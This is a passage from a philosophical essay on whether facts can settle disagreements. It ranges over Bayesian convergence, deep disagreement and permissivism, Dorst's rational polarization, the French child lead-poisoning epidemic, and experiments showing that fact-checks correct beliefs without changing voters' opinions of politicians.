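David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a well-known convergence theorem in 1962 about two people who update by Bayes's rule on the same growing series of observations. If the two agree at the start about which events have probability zero, each can be certain that their predictions about later observations will become arbitrarily close.

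This is a strong result with strict conditions. Both people must accept every observation as correct. The condition about zero also covers claims about the long run, so it fails if Jonas is certain that the site's long-run accuracy will be exactly 30 per cent and Marta isn't. The theorem sets no limit on how many observations they will need. It also covers only predictions of what they will observe, and nobody can observe whether a record of eight in ten is good enough to believe the site. Marta and Jonas could therefore make all the same predictions and still disagree about whether to believe it.

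### When the checks are in dispute

Nadia starts with the same opinion of the site as Marta, and Tom with the same opinion as Jonas. They also check 200 stories, but Nadia counts a story as right if police reports support it, and Tom if the neighbourhood chat group does. Nadia finds 160 right and Tom finds 60, so her estimate is now 168/210, or 0.80, and his is 63/210, or 0.30. These are the same estimates they started with, but each is now based on 210 stories instead of 10 and will be much harder to change.

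This is closer to what de Ridder (2021), in *Deep Disagreements and Political Polarization*, calls a deep disagreement. Deep disagreements come in clusters, and the people in them don't agree on how to resolve them. For example, a doctor and an opponent of vaccination disagree about whether vaccines can cause autism, which is a factual question, but also about how much weight to give different sources. In an ordinary dispute, such as one between friends about their shares of a restaurant bill, people disagree about one thing and agree on what to do, which here is to redo the sum. De Ridder counts a disagreement as deep only if it would survive full disclosure, which excludes cases where one person has never heard of the other's principle and would accept it at once.

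The term "deep disagreement" comes from the philosopher Robert Fogelin. His 1985 paper *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* argues that people can resolve a dispute by argument only if they share a background of beliefs and preferences. If the dispute comes from a clash between their backgrounds, they have nothing to appeal to. On Lynch's narrower account, people disagree deeply when they accept different fundamental epistemic principles, meaning principles that no one can defend without arguing in a circle.

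De Ridder thinks that hardly any real disputes are that deep. Only an imaginary sceptic rejects perception, memory and induction altogether. In Lynch's own example, a creationist and an evolutionary biologist both trust their eyes and what other people tell them, but they disagree about more specific principles, such as how to interpret historical texts. Such principles can still be fundamental for a particular person, who won't give them up and can't offer independent reasons for them. De Ridder doesn't think this has to be stubbornness, since applying basic principles to the real world takes judgement, and there may be more than one reasonable way to do it.

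So depth is a matter of degree, and Nadia and Tom can still test some claims together. They both trust their own eyes, so they could pick stories about roadworks, go and look, and see whether the police or the chat group had it right. This won't help much with collisions from years ago, and Tom may say that the police are honest only about roadworks. But it gives them some cases whose outcomes they both accept.

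### Defending a norm by using it

If Nadia and Tom did reach a principle that one accepts and the other rejects, with nothing more basic to appeal to, the one who accepts it could defend it only by using it. Galileo was in the same position with Observation.

Even logic has this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of soundness proofs, which logicians use to show that the rules of a logical system never lead from truths to a falsehood. One such rule is modus ponens, which takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", and the proofs themselves use it. The problem is more obvious for induction, which we defend by its past success.

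A circular defence of a norm does little to answer somebody who rejects that norm. A man might always expect the opposite of what has happened so far. This policy has failed every time, so by that policy he should expect it to succeed next time. He can use the policy to defend itself, just as we defend induction by using induction.

But using a norm to assess itself can also give someone a reason to abandon it. If Tom believes whatever most people in the chat group say, and most of them say that the group is full of nonsense, he has a reason by his own standards to stop believing them. Philosophers use this kind of adjustment in a method called reflective equilibrium. We start with our general standards and our judgements about particular cases, and where they conflict we revise whichever we are less sure of. This doesn't require a neutral starting point, but people who start with very different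 views may still disagree at the end.

Field accepts the circle but thinks norms can still evolve rationally. A person has many policies, and some of them are about when to change the others. Suppose Tom has a policy of dropping any source that keeps contradicting what he sees. If he sees the road open on days when the chat group insists it is closed, he will stop trusting the group. He will have changed his mind by his own standards, without needing Nadia's.

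This can't go on for ever. If some policy is the highest one guiding Tom's beliefs, he has no further policy for when to change it. Field points out that Tom can still evaluate it and may even disapprove of it. Some philosophical sceptics seem to be in this position, since they disapprove of the policies they still use to form beliefs. Field calls this highly undesirable but not incoherent.

Facts can also lead people to change a norm without being evidence against it. Hilary Putnam suggested that results in quantum mechanics might count against the distributive law of logic, by which "A, and either B or C" implies "either A and B, or A and C". Field thinks Putnam gave far too little support for this, and adds that even if Putnam had been right, the results might only have prompted us to reconsider whether there was a good conceptual case for the law. He compares this with someone who learns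 that there is no Santa Claus and then develops a free logic, which allows names that refer to nothing. Similarly, a run of false rumours about Tom himself might lead him to think about the group's standards for the first time.

### When to keep trusting one's own norms

Barker (2023) argues in *Deep Disagreement, Epistemic Norms, and Epistemic Self-trust* that how Tom should respond when he discovers that Nadia follows different norms depends on how much experience they share.

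Barker defines a deep disagreement as one that arises because two people competently follow different epistemic norms, whether or not they realise it. In his first example, two colleagues, Tessa and Connie, disagree about whether Covid-19 was created in a laboratory. Connie grew up in a closed religious community and later joined online conspiracy groups, and she prefers explanations in which somebody intended what happened. Tessa has no such preference and sides with most scientists.

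It would make little sense for Tessa to give up her norm but keep the belief she based on it, unless another norm supported the belief. So if Connie's disagreement obliged Tessa to give up the norm, Tessa would have to reconsider her opinion on every question where someone might suspect a conspiracy. Many philosophers conclude that people in Tessa's position should stand firm.

Barker agrees about Tessa but doesn't think this holds for every deep disagreement. In his other example, two experienced doctors, Empany and Evitt, have the same clinical evidence about a patient. The guidelines favour treatment B, which the patient is very worried about. Evitt's medical school taught him to rely only on scientific and clinical evidence, and he recommends B. Empany's school taught her to give some weight to what she learns by empathising with patients, and she recommends A. They rarely disagree, and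 each has plenty of evidence that the other is competent. In this case it is much less clear that either doctor should be unmoved by the disagreement.

To explain the difference, Barker considers how people acquire norms. We watch whom others trust and what they criticise, and in time we see one witness as credible and another as shifty without applying a rule. Following a norm therefore involves trusting our own way of seeing things. Barker thinks another person's norm gives us reason to doubt ours if we can be expected to imagine being guided by it, which takes more than predicting what it recommends. We can usually do this only if we have worked with people who follow the norm and relied on them. The doctors have done so, so each should doubt their own norm. Tessa probably hasn't had this kind of contact with people like Connie, so she may keep trusting her own norm.

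There are two qualifications. People who can't tell that their dispute comes from a difference in norms should treat it as an ordinary dispute. And people should defer to experts whose norms they can't imagine following, if their own norms imply that the experts know better.

This account fits the common experience that a trusted colleague's dissent is more unsettling than a stranger's. However, it seems to reward isolation. If Evitt had trained and worked where nobody gave any weight to empathy, he might be entitled to ignore Empany, though her norm would be no worse a guide to the truth. Barker does require that a person's norms be epistemically adequate before trust in them is well founded, so Connie can't excuse a bad norm by avoiding people who lack it. But he leaves open whether an adequate norm must be true, tend to lead to truth, or just produce consistent beliefs. Almagro and Lynch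 could both accept Barker's advice and still disagree about whether facts determine which norms are good.

### How many attitudes the evidence permits

Almagro's view that people can reasonably disagree given the same information is a form of permissivism, which holds that a body of evidence sometimes allows more than one reasonable attitude to a claim. The opposing view, the uniqueness thesis, holds that it never does.

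Disagreement among reasonable people is often used to defend permissivism, but it isn't enough because they usually have different evidence. De Ridder observes that people with different upbringings and educations can sensibly trust different experts, but many of the experiences that make up an upbringing are evidence. Marta and Jonas are a better test if their imagined records don't stand for real observations. If neither has seen the site before, a defender of uniqueness will say that at most one of their starting opinions was reasonable.

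Roger White gave an influential argument for uniqueness in 2005. Suppose your evidence permits you to believe that the lights were faulty and equally permits you to believe that they weren't. Then it's hard to see why you should weigh the evidence, since taking a pill that gives you one of the two beliefs at random would also leave you with a permitted belief. White finds this absurd and concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

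Permissivists reply that taking the pill looks like a bad idea to anyone who already has standards for weighing evidence. Under the squared-error score from the last section, Marta, at 0.8, expects a penalty of 0.16 for her own opinion and 0.41 for Jonas's. A pill that gave her one or the other at random would have an expected penalty of 0.285. Jonas, at 0.3, expects 0.21 for his own opinion and 0.46 for hers. Each can therefore think the other's opinion is permitted and still have a good reason not to adopt it.

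This works for Marta and Jonas because they already have opinions. It doesn't help Petra much, because she has read the story but has no view yet about news sites. If both starting points are permitted, she may pick either, and from her perspective she could decide by flipping a coin. A permissivist could accept that Petra is in this unusual position, or could say that the same evidence permits different attitudes only for people who already have different standards.

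Neither permissivism nor uniqueness settles whether justification is objective. Realists can be permissivists, since there could be a fact that the evidence allows either a 0.8 or a 0.3 credence. An evaluativist can accept a norm that allows only one attitude for each body of evidence while holding that the norm is neither correct nor incorrect. But uniqueness would prevent Marta and Jonas from ending their dispute by agreeing that they have the same evidence and are both reasonable.

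### Whether reasonable people can expect to drift apart

Before Marta read the story, she thought the site equally likely to report that the lights were faulty and that they were working. Her confidence would rise to 0.8 in one case and fall to 0.2 in the other, which averages to the 0.5 she already held. Jonas expected to go to 0.3 or 0.7, which also average 0.5. Both could be sure that the story would move their opinions further apart, but neither could expect to move in a particular direction. This is always so in standard Bayesian models. If you rationally expected to become more confident of something later, you should be more confident of it now.

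Yet Dorst (2023) points out in *Rational Polarization* that people can often predict which way their opinions will move. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. He had no opinion on a disputed distinction in the philosophy of language, but he knew that most students at Oxford accepted it and most at Harvard rejected it. Once he chose Oxford, he could expect to become more confident in the distinction, although his choice was no evidence for it. Dorst tells a similar story about his own politics. He went to a liberal university while an old friend took a job in a rural town, and both could have predicted how their views on guns would diverge.

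Dorst attributes such cases to ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that leaves a rational person unsure how to respond to it. Most other explanations attribute them to irrationality. Dorst's example is a word puzzle, given here with invented figures. Petra looks at 100 strings of letters with gaps, such as P _ A N _ T, and judges whether any English word fits each one. At first she gives each an even chance of having a solution. Half of them have one, and she finds it for 30 of those 50.

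When Petra finds a word, she can be certain that there is one. When she doesn't, there may be none or she may have missed it, and Dorst thinks she should stay fairly near 0.5. If she drops to 0.43, her average confidence over the 100 puzzles is (30 × 1 + 70 × 0.43)/100, or about 0.60. If she also treats the puzzles as independent, she will be about 99 per cent confident that more than half have solutions, which she thought slightly unlikely at the start. Still, her searches have made her more accurate about the individual puzzles, reducing her average squared-error penalty from 0.25 to 0.16.

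Assuming that a rational update is one people should expect to help them, Dorst proves that ambiguous evidence is necessary and sufficient for predictable polarization to be rational. He suggests that political opinions drift in much the same way. If we find it easier to spot flaws in arguments against our side, we will spot them more often, and each flaw we find is real.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, sets out to defend Bayesian orthodoxy against Dorst. The puzzle example can illustrate one possible defence. Petra failed on 70 puzzles, 20 of which had solutions, so after each failure her confidence that the puzzle had a solution should have dropped to 20/70, or 0.29. Her average would then have stayed at 0.5, and her penalty would have been 0.14, which is better than 0.16. On this view, she drifted because she lowered her confidence too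 little after failing. Her uncertainty about how good she was at puzzles doesn't justify the drift, because she could have averaged over the possibilities. Dorst has to assume that she was unsure what a rational person would conclude from the failure itself. Standard models exclude that kind of doubt, and he thinks excluding it is unrealistic.

Another difficulty is that someone who can foresee the drift can correct for it. If Petra knows that a long series of puzzles will leave her nearly certain that most have solutions, she should discount that certainty when she reaches it. Dorst can answer that she made no single mistake that she could correct, but she doesn't need to find one to distrust her final confidence.

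Whether or not Dorst is right about rationality, his cases suggest that a lasting disagreement doesn't have to come from different standards. In a 2018 poll he cites, 89 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats agreed that guns increase safety. How guns affect the number of deaths is a factual question, and people's views on it could diverge because they found different evidence easy to recognise.

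### When only one side takes the question as factual

Suppose a council traffic officer tells a public meeting that a junction isn't dangerous, because ten collisions in two years is about average for the county. Tom replies that of course it's dangerous, since a cyclist got hurt there. The officer explains the figures again. Tom accepts them, but he thinks no street should have that many collisions and that the county average is a disgrace.

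Osorio and Villanueva call this sort of dispute, in which one side treats the issue as factual and the other as evaluative, a crossed disagreement. In *Expressivism and Crossed Disagreements* (2019), they argue that contextualism, roughly the view that context supplies the standard behind a word like "dangerous", can't account for such disputes. They think we need some expressivist assumptions to detect and prevent them. They don't object to citing experts as such, but they want people to consider the effects of doing so when it makes a disagreement crossed. If the officer had brought in an engineer to confirm the average, people at the meeting might have concluded that Tom had lost an argument about numbers.

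We may not need a theory of meaning to notice this, since we could ask Tom and the officer what would change their minds. A realist could do the same and add that there is a fact about how many collisions are too many.

People make the opposite mistake when they put a factual dispute down to different values or perspectives. Tessa and Connie have a factual question to discuss even though their norms differ so much. Both want to know where the virus came from, and Connie's norm is a good one for that purpose only if hidden intentions are behind events as often as she thinks. They could test this on cases whose outcomes both accept, such as power cuts that turned out to be sabotage or a fallen tree. If Connie refuses to accept the outcomes, or is so certain that no record would change her mind, the dispute will be very hard to end, but it will still be about how often hidden intentions are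 behind events.

Empany and Evitt's dispute is of both kinds. If "best" means most likely to cure the patient, a hospital could compare the results of doctors who give weight to empathy with those of doctors who don't. If it also means sparing the patient a treatment he dreads, the doctors have to decide how much chance of recovery is worth giving up to spare him, which the comparison won't settle.

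The dispute over the news site also had a normative part. Jonas started as if he had already seen the site get 3 stories right and 7 wrong, and he came round after 200 checks. If he had started as if he had seen 300 right and 700 wrong, he would have needed 20,000. How firmly he should have held his opinion before he had any evidence is a normative question, which checking the site's archive doesn't settle. He and Marta can leave it open if he starts with the shorter record, because after 200 checks it makes almost no difference. If he starts with the longer one, they may have to sign the letter to the insurer before the evidence from the archive brings them to agree.

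## What facts can settle between rival narratives

Nadia and Tom disagree about more than a news site. Each believes a whole story about the junction, made up of many claims, so evidence might refute one part without affecting the rest. Villanueva examines a similar case from French public health, taken from a book by the doctor and anthropologist Didier Fassin.

In the mid-1980s, French doctors knew of only a few children with lead poisoning. By the mid-1990s the figure was 85,500, although the amount of lead in old paint, water and air had hardly changed. A large study at the end of the 1980s found that 99 per cent of the affected children were of African origin, most from sub-Saharan families. Lead harms children's brains and, in severe cases, kills them. People argued about why the number had risen so much and why the disease affected these children in particular.

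### How a few cases became 85,500

Fassin (2024), in *Santé publique*, gives two reasons for the rise. Doctors began testing the blood of children at risk, so they found cases that nobody had noticed. Health authorities also lowered the amount of lead that counts as poisoning, because studies kept finding effects on thinking and behaviour at lower levels. Cases therefore became more common while visibly ill children became rarer.

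Villanueva describes the 85,500 cases as officially recognised, but doctors had never diagnosed most of these children. According to Santé publique France's *Screening for lead poisoning in a population of children*, a panel at Inserm, the national medical research institute, estimated in 1999 that 85,000 children aged one to six, about 2.1 per cent of the age group, had at least 100 micrograms of lead per litre of blood. In 2001 the authorities received only 423 reports of poisoned children. The two numbers don't conflict, because the 423 were only the children whom doctors had found and reported.

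The standard for lead poisoning has changed several times. In *Plumbism reinvented*, Fassin and Naudé (2004) say that French doctors treated a blood lead level above 250 micrograms as abnormal in 1985, and that the standard had fallen to 150 by the early 1990s. It later fell to 100. *Screening for Elevated Blood Lead Levels in Children* reports that the share of young children above 100 micrograms dropped from 2.1 per cent in 1995 to 0.1 per cent in 2009, so by that standard the problem had almost disappeared. France's public health council then recommended acting at 50 micrograms, which put an expected 75,600 children above that level, nearly as many as in the 1990s. In 2012, US officials halved their standard, and according to Rosner and Markowitz (2012) this nearly doubled the estimated number of children at risk, from about a quarter of a million.

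Fassin's conclusion from cases like this, that numbers have many truths which contradict one another, seems too strong. Anyone can agree both that 2.1 per cent of children were above 100 micrograms in 1995 and that 75,600 were above 50 some years later. In Ecuador, another of his examples, revised figures for deaths in childbirth served first to justify a request for foreign aid and then to show that the aid had worked. We can only complain about this if we think some figures were more accurate than others.

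It is harder to say which level is safe. Villanueva accepts that the answer may depend on perspective, because it depends on which effects people find acceptable. Facts still limit the possible answers. Someone who thinks 250 micrograms does no harm is mistaken, and Santé publique France's *Lead poisoning in children* warns of irreversible damage even below 50. If "safe" means completely harmless, the evidence suggests 50 isn't safe either, whatever anyone's perspective. But a health authority also needs a level at which to send inspectors and order repairs. Two officials could accept all the same studies and still disagree about how much harm justifies the expense.

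### Four explanations and the evidence against them

The first children Paris doctors identified in the 1980s came from Malian families. Fassin and Naudé report that 85 per cent of the city's severe cases in that decade were children from sub-Saharan African families. Villanueva gives 99 per cent, but that figure covers all affected children of African origin, so both may be right. Villanueva discusses four explanations people offered.

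| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The study was biased, because its sample came from clinics that served mostly African families. | Only a quarter of the children in the sample came from sub-Saharan families. |
| The real cause is poverty, so all working-class children are equally at risk. | Most French working-class families had nothing like this rate of poisoning. |
| African families' make-up, cooking pots or ink for Qur'anic tablets poisoned the children. | Researchers found no systematic link with the make-up or the ink, and the pots were the same ones that people used all over France. |
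| The children ate paint because of a West African custom of eating earth. | In the United States, lead poisoning mostly affected Black children in communities that had no connection with this custom. |

To see why the make-up of the sample matters, suppose doctors test 400 children for lead poisoning, 100 of them from sub-Saharan families, and find 20 cases, 17 of them among those 100. The rate is 17 per cent among those 100 and 1 per cent among the others. Choosing different clinics could change how many children from sub-Saharan families were in the sample, but it wouldn't explain why they were seventeen times as likely to have lead poisoning as the other children tested.

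Poverty was nearly the right explanation. In 1987, Paris doctors compared 82 children from run-down housing with 40 from recently built homes, and found lead levels above 250 micrograms in 9 per cent of the first group and none of the second. Families from sub-Saharan Africa were much more likely to live in run-down buildings with old lead paint. Many had arrived after France closed its borders to immigration and had no residence permit. Employers discriminated against them, and they could rarely get social housing. Bad housing was the cause, but it didn't affect all poor families equally.

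The evidence about ink and make-up is weaker than Villanueva suggests. Fassin and Naudé call the tests of these substances inconclusive, which is different from finding no lead. But when doctors tested the residents of two buildings in 1986, they found lead poisoning in four of the seven children but only one of the 45 adults. If the make-up or the cooking had been the main source, more of the adults should have been affected. This isn't decisive, because children may be more sensitive to the same source. The paint in the apartments contained large amounts of lead, and parents had seen their children scratching off the paint below the windowsills.

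Some children did eat paint. In 1986 the father of a comatose two-year-old girl told doctors that she regularly ate paint at home, and her blood contained 2,630 micrograms of lead per litre. But in 1913 doctors in Baltimore had found a five-year-old boy from a children's home gnawing the paint on his hospital crib, and his behaviour could be explained without a West African custom. Children can also breathe in lead dust.

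Villanueva points out that all four explanations suited people who didn't want to pay for renovating buildings or rehousing families. This is a good reason to examine them carefully, but it isn't what makes them false, since an official with the worst motives could have been right about the pots.

### The parts of a narrative

Fassin distinguishes between the social construction and the social production of the epidemic. Doctors and campaigners constructed the public health problem by testing children, moving the threshold and persuading officials to act. Policies on immigration, housing and jobs produced the poisoning by leaving African families with the worst buildings. Fassin thinks we need both ideas, because the disease seems unreal if we talk only about construction, and we forget how much work people had to do to get it recognised if we talk only about production.

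We can divide a narrative into its factual statements, its causal claims, its choice of what to focus on and its evaluations.

| Part | Example | What evidence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | "These families use pots that contain lead." | Show that it is true or false, by testing the pots |
| Causal claims | "Bad housing is why African children have more lead poisoning." | Support or undermine it, by comparing children in different housing |
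| Selection | The story describes children eating paint but leaves out the state of the walls. | Show that the omission gives people false expectations |
| Appraisal | "Renovating these buildings isn't worth the money." | Establish the costs and benefits, and show whether people apply their standards consistently |

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about which cause to name. When a child eats lead paint, both the eating and the lead are necessary for that poisoning. One person may say that the habit caused it and another that the paint did, though they agree that the child would not have been poisoned without both. A campaigner whom Fassin and Naudé interviewed insisted that the main cause was the lead and not the habit. Evidence supports this emphasis if the aim is to protect children, because removing the paint also protects those who breathe in the dust. Someone who mainly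 wants to avoid paying for repairs may prefer to talk about the habit. The evidence can't settle which aim he should have, but it does show that teaching parents to prevent the habit would leave many children at risk.

A selection of true statements can mislead. This holds even though selection is the part of a narrative that seems most like a matter of perspective, since nobody can mention everything. Suppose Tom tells people that cyclists ignored the lights in three of the ten collisions, but not that the depot's vans were involved in eight. We could ask his listeners to guess how many collisions involved the vans. If most guess two or three, Tom's story has misled them.

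He can correct this by adding the missing fact, and Nadia can do the same with whatever Tom thinks she has left out. They may end up with the same facts and still centre their stories on different ones, hers on the drivers' working hours and his on the design of the cycle lane. If neither story is misleading about the facts or the causes, it's hard to see what further fact would show that one of them has the wrong centre. Tom and Nadia may just want to prevent different things.

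Almagro makes a stronger claim about selection. He grants that we want to call some claims in the lead case false because of the facts, but he says that finding the relevant facts depends on a perspective, which we must be able to revise. The history of the case supports his view of how people search. The Paris doctors first tested the tap water because they had learned that lead poisoning came from water. Other people looked for the cause in African customs, and campaigners who visited the United States in 1989 came back with evidence about housing. But the water was normal, and the pots people suspected were ordinary French ones. So a perspective can influence which questions people ask without determining the answers.

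### The charge of playing politics

Villanueva agrees with Almagro that people often present partisan views as neutral science, and he thinks the four explanations are examples of this. But he worries about what happens when someone really is reporting the facts.

Villanueva borrows an example from a book by Lynch. A climate scientist tells a US congressional hearing that climate change is real and that she is only saying what the evidence shows. A senator replies that the evidence is inconclusive and that she is "playing politics". She can cite papers or mention the scientific consensus, but many people associate climate research with liberal politics, so this may only confirm their suspicions. Villanueva thinks she needs to be able to say that her claim is neutral, which she can't do if Almagro is right that neutrality is a myth.

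Villanueva says that something similar could happen to Hugo Mercier, a psychologist who argues that people are good at deciding whom to trust. The writer Martin Gurri recommended Mercier's book in an interview. In the same interview, as Villanueva describes it, Gurri argued that the public had chosen President Trump wisely and should give him special leeway. If people hear this argument often enough, they may come to see Mercier's research as a defence of authoritarian politics, although nothing in it supports that.

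The problem is especially awkward for Almagro because he supports the political turn in analytic philosophy, which judges theories partly by whether they help us detect and resist injustice. Governments need public support to act on climate change, so a theory that leaves the scientist without a defence does badly by this standard.

This argument assumes that claiming neutrality is her only defence. It also shows at most that it would be useful for her claim to be neutral, not that it is. The lead case is better evidence for Villanueva's conclusion. Whether the ink had anything to do with the poisoning doesn't depend on who is assessing it, which is a reason to think that some claims are neutral in the relevant sense.

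### What Almagro's replies concede

Almagro's preferred reply is that the scientist should defend her claim as descriptive, not as neutral. He holds that descriptive claims depend on perspectives too, so she can still say that she is describing the climate truly.

This would be a good answer if the senator accepted that her claim is descriptive. But Almagro also says that whether a judgement is descriptive or evaluative is itself a normative question, which neutral facts can't settle. The senator could therefore deny that she is describing anything, and they would have to argue about that. Her best response may be to say what would prove her wrong, such as a century of measurements showing no warming in the oceans or the air. She can do this without claiming to speak from no perspective. If the senator can't say what would prove him wrong, the audience has some reason to think that he is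 the one playing politics.

Almagro also distinguishes two ways a claim can be partisan. "Abortion should always be legal" is partisan in its aim. "Abortion is legal in this country" may become partisan as a consequence of people using it in a political fight, but it was true before they did. He suggests that "Climate change is real" is partisan only in this second way. He adds that in Mercier's case we can just say that Gurri's side has misread the research. Mercier's work suggests that polarized people don't have defective minds, but this doesn't mean that they are especially wise.

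The distinction is useful, though a speaker's aim doesn't determine whether a claim is true. A campaigner whose only aim is to win votes might say that abortion is legal, and she would still be right. More importantly, the reply places the connection with ideology after "how things in fact are", which concedes most of what Villanueva wanted. It implies that the climate is a certain way before anyone takes a political interest in it, and that this makes the scientist's claim true.

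Almagro considers making the concession explicit by adopting David Beaver and Jason Stanley's view that the meaning of a claim is always relative to an ideology, while its truth can depend on how things are. He says that accepting this view might commit him to a minimal kind of neutrality, and that he doesn't have to accept it. But it's hard to see how his distinction between aims and consequences could work without something like it. Villanueva can grant that the scientist judges from a perspective, since he only needs her claim to be true or false regardless of who assesses it.

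Almagro finally suggests that we could build a neutral narrative when it helps, while holding in theory that neutrality doesn't exist. For example, a public campaign about climate change might present the facts as neutral because this is the best way to get people to listen. But this works only as long as the audience doesn't know the theory. A senator who had read Almagro could quote him, and the scientist would be in a worse position than before. She would also be telling people something that isn't true according to the theory.

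Almagro calls his replies "only partly satisfying", and he gives an example that troubles him. His grandfather once hit his father, then five, on the head with a branch and left him unconscious, because he wrongly thought the boy had stolen a tomato plant. An aunt has since written that there was a great deal of education and respect in that home. Almagro says this is false whatever anyone's perspective or ideology, and that he isn't willing to consider the alternative.

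This goes further than anything Villanueva asked for, because "respect" and "education" in this sense are evaluative terms, while Villanueva's examples were about pots and ink. Almagro says that any perspective that allows us to call such treatment education is the wrong one. Realists and evaluativists could both accept this, for different reasons. Either way, Almagro has some ordinary evidence on his side, because his aunt did not raise her own children like that. He suspects that she disagrees with him only in the abstract. How she treated her children can show that her story about the past doesn't fit the standards she lives by, though it can't prove that the beating was wrong.

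### Whether a corrected fact changes the interpretation

Almagro doubts that neutrality would help much in polarized disputes, because he thinks people don't usually accept a narrative for being neutral. Researchers have tested the related question of whether people who accept a corrected fact also change how they interpret it or whom they support.

Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues (2007), in *Same facts, different interpretations*, followed the same Americans over time as conditions in the Iraq war changed. Most held similar and fairly accurate beliefs about the facts, whichever party they supported. But they interpreted the facts differently along party lines, and these interpretations shaped their opinions of how the government was handling the war. The better-informed were also better at finding interpretations that supported their party. Lynch mentions similar research by Dan Kahan,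 which found that clever and knowledgeable people are often more polarized.

A survey like this can show that opinions were correlated with interpretations, but it's less clear which came first. People who had already made up their minds about the war may have chosen interpretations to match. Experiments can test this better because the researchers decide who sees which facts.

*How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard 2019) describes four experiments in the United States and Denmark in which participants read either good or bad news about economic growth, chosen at random. Supporters of different parties changed their view of the economy in the same way, but they credited their own party for good news and blamed somebody else for bad news. They also read reasonable arguments for and against holding the government responsible, and found the same arguments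 much more or less persuasive depending on whether the news was good or bad.

This looks like plain bias, and some of it probably is. But people who reason well from different starting points could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of the president both think it equally likely that his policies control growth or make no difference. If they make no difference, good and bad news are equally likely. If they control growth, the supporter expects good news with probability 0.9, and the opponent with probability 0.1. By Bayes's rule, their probabilities that the president's policies control growth become:

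| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Opponent | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The supporter gives the president credit for growth and doesn't blame him for a recession, and the opponent does the reverse. Both have calculated correctly, as Marta and Jonas did with the news site. They disagree about whether the president's policies are good for growth, a factual question they could test against the records of many governments. If the supporter kept excusing bad years after a long run of them, we would have better reason to call it bias.

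An experiment in which people accept a fact and still disagree doesn't show that only values divide them. They may also disagree about causes, which evidence can address, though one piece of economic news is very weak evidence.

### Whether a corrected fact changes the vote

Donald Trump's 2016 convention speech described an epidemic of violent crime. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues gave some people an article about his claims, others the same article with FBI figures showing a long fall in crime, and a control group an article about birdwatching. Some of those who saw the figures also read a statement by Trump's campaign chairman rejecting them, and in one version he suggested that the FBI had political motives. In a second experiment, on the night of a televised debate, the researchers corrected Trump's claims about jobs in Michigan and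 Ohio.

The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, and they worked even when his campaign chairman attacked them. But they had no measurable effect on people's opinions of Trump. The magazine Reason reports that the study didn't test a false claim by his opponent, Hillary Clinton. Trump's reputation for exaggeration may also have prepared his supporters to explain away his mistakes.

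A much larger replication found the same thing four years later. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments, with 17,681 people in total, run during the last two months of the 2020 campaign. The experiments used 21 pieces of real misinformation and the articles in which the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had corrected them. For each topic, a participant saw nothing, the misinformation alone, or the misinformation followed by the correction. Participants then rated how accurate the claim was and how sure they were, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a scale from 0 (certain it was false) to 100 (certain it was true).

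| Effect | Size |
|---|---|
| Misinformation, compared with seeing nothing | False beliefs rose by 4.3 points |
| Correction, compared with misinformation alone | False beliefs fell by 10.5 points |
| Effect left a week or more later | About 66 per cent |
| Effect left after more than two weeks | About 50 per cent |
| Change in feelings towards politicians and groups, also out of 100 | Less than 0.25 points |

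None of the corrections made false beliefs more common. The participants came from online panels, not a random sample of voters, but other work suggests that the main result doesn't depend on this. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues used nationally representative data from around the 2020 and 2022 elections and found that even Trump's supporters changed their minds about claims of electoral fraud when they saw fact-checks.

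People can therefore learn that a politician said something false without liking the politician any less. This may be reasonable. A voter who learns that crime has fallen may still care more about taxes or the courts, and may have expected politicians to exaggerate anyway. But someone who supported a candidate mainly because they thought crime was rising, and who supported the candidate just as much after learning it was falling, would need to explain why. We can't tell from the average effects which kind of voter is more common. It would help to ask people, before they see the correction, how much the claim matters to their vote.

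Some disagreement in surveys may also be insincere. Nyhan and colleagues mention an experiment by Khanna and Sood in which people gave more correct answers when they were rewarded for them, but also thought the study less fair. This suggests that some people give the answer that suits their party when they gain nothing by being right. An argument about facts can then be a way of showing loyalty, and more facts may not end it.

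### What fact-checkers judge

Fact-checkers sometimes respond to what a statement implies as well as what it says. Nyhan and colleagues point out that Trump's speech did not say that crime had risen. He called crime an epidemic, which might lead listeners to infer that it was rising. The Associated Press responded with the rate of violent crime, which fell from 758 reported crimes per 100,000 people in 1991 to 366 in 2014. These figures refute the inference that crime was rising, but not the claim that 366 is still an epidemic, which is a judgment about the number.

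PolitiFact also gives its verdicts in labels such as "Pants on Fire", which express both that a statement is false and how bad the falsehood is. Two fact-checkers who disagreed about the figures in Trump's speech could look them up. But they could agree on every figure and still choose different labels if one held the speaker responsible for what listeners will infer and the other judged only the words.

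People also differ in how much they trust fact-checkers. In the 2020 experiments, Democrats changed their minds more than Republicans after corrections of claims that favored their own side. Coppock and colleagues suggest that this may be because Democrats have a better opinion of PolitiFact. They also suggest that Republicans may have seen the false claims more often before the experiment, since misinformation that favored Republicans seems to have circulated more widely. The experiments weren't designed to separate these explanations.

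If it is a matter of trust, Republicans and Democrats may be like Marta and Jonas with the news site. They could check how often PolitiFact gets its figures right. It would be harder to check whether it chooses the right statements to examine, since there is no list of all the statements that deserved examination. But they could agree on a rule, such as checking every figure either candidate gives in a debate, and see whether the results still favoured one side.

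A correction isn't right because it changes people's minds. The misinformation in the 2020 experiments changed people's minds too, by an average of 4.3 points. If PolitiFact's articles had persuaded nobody, the false claims would still have been false, and we would have known this from the same records. The tests of the cooking pots would likewise have given the same result if every official in Paris had ignored them. Many officials did more or less ignore the evidence about housing for several years.
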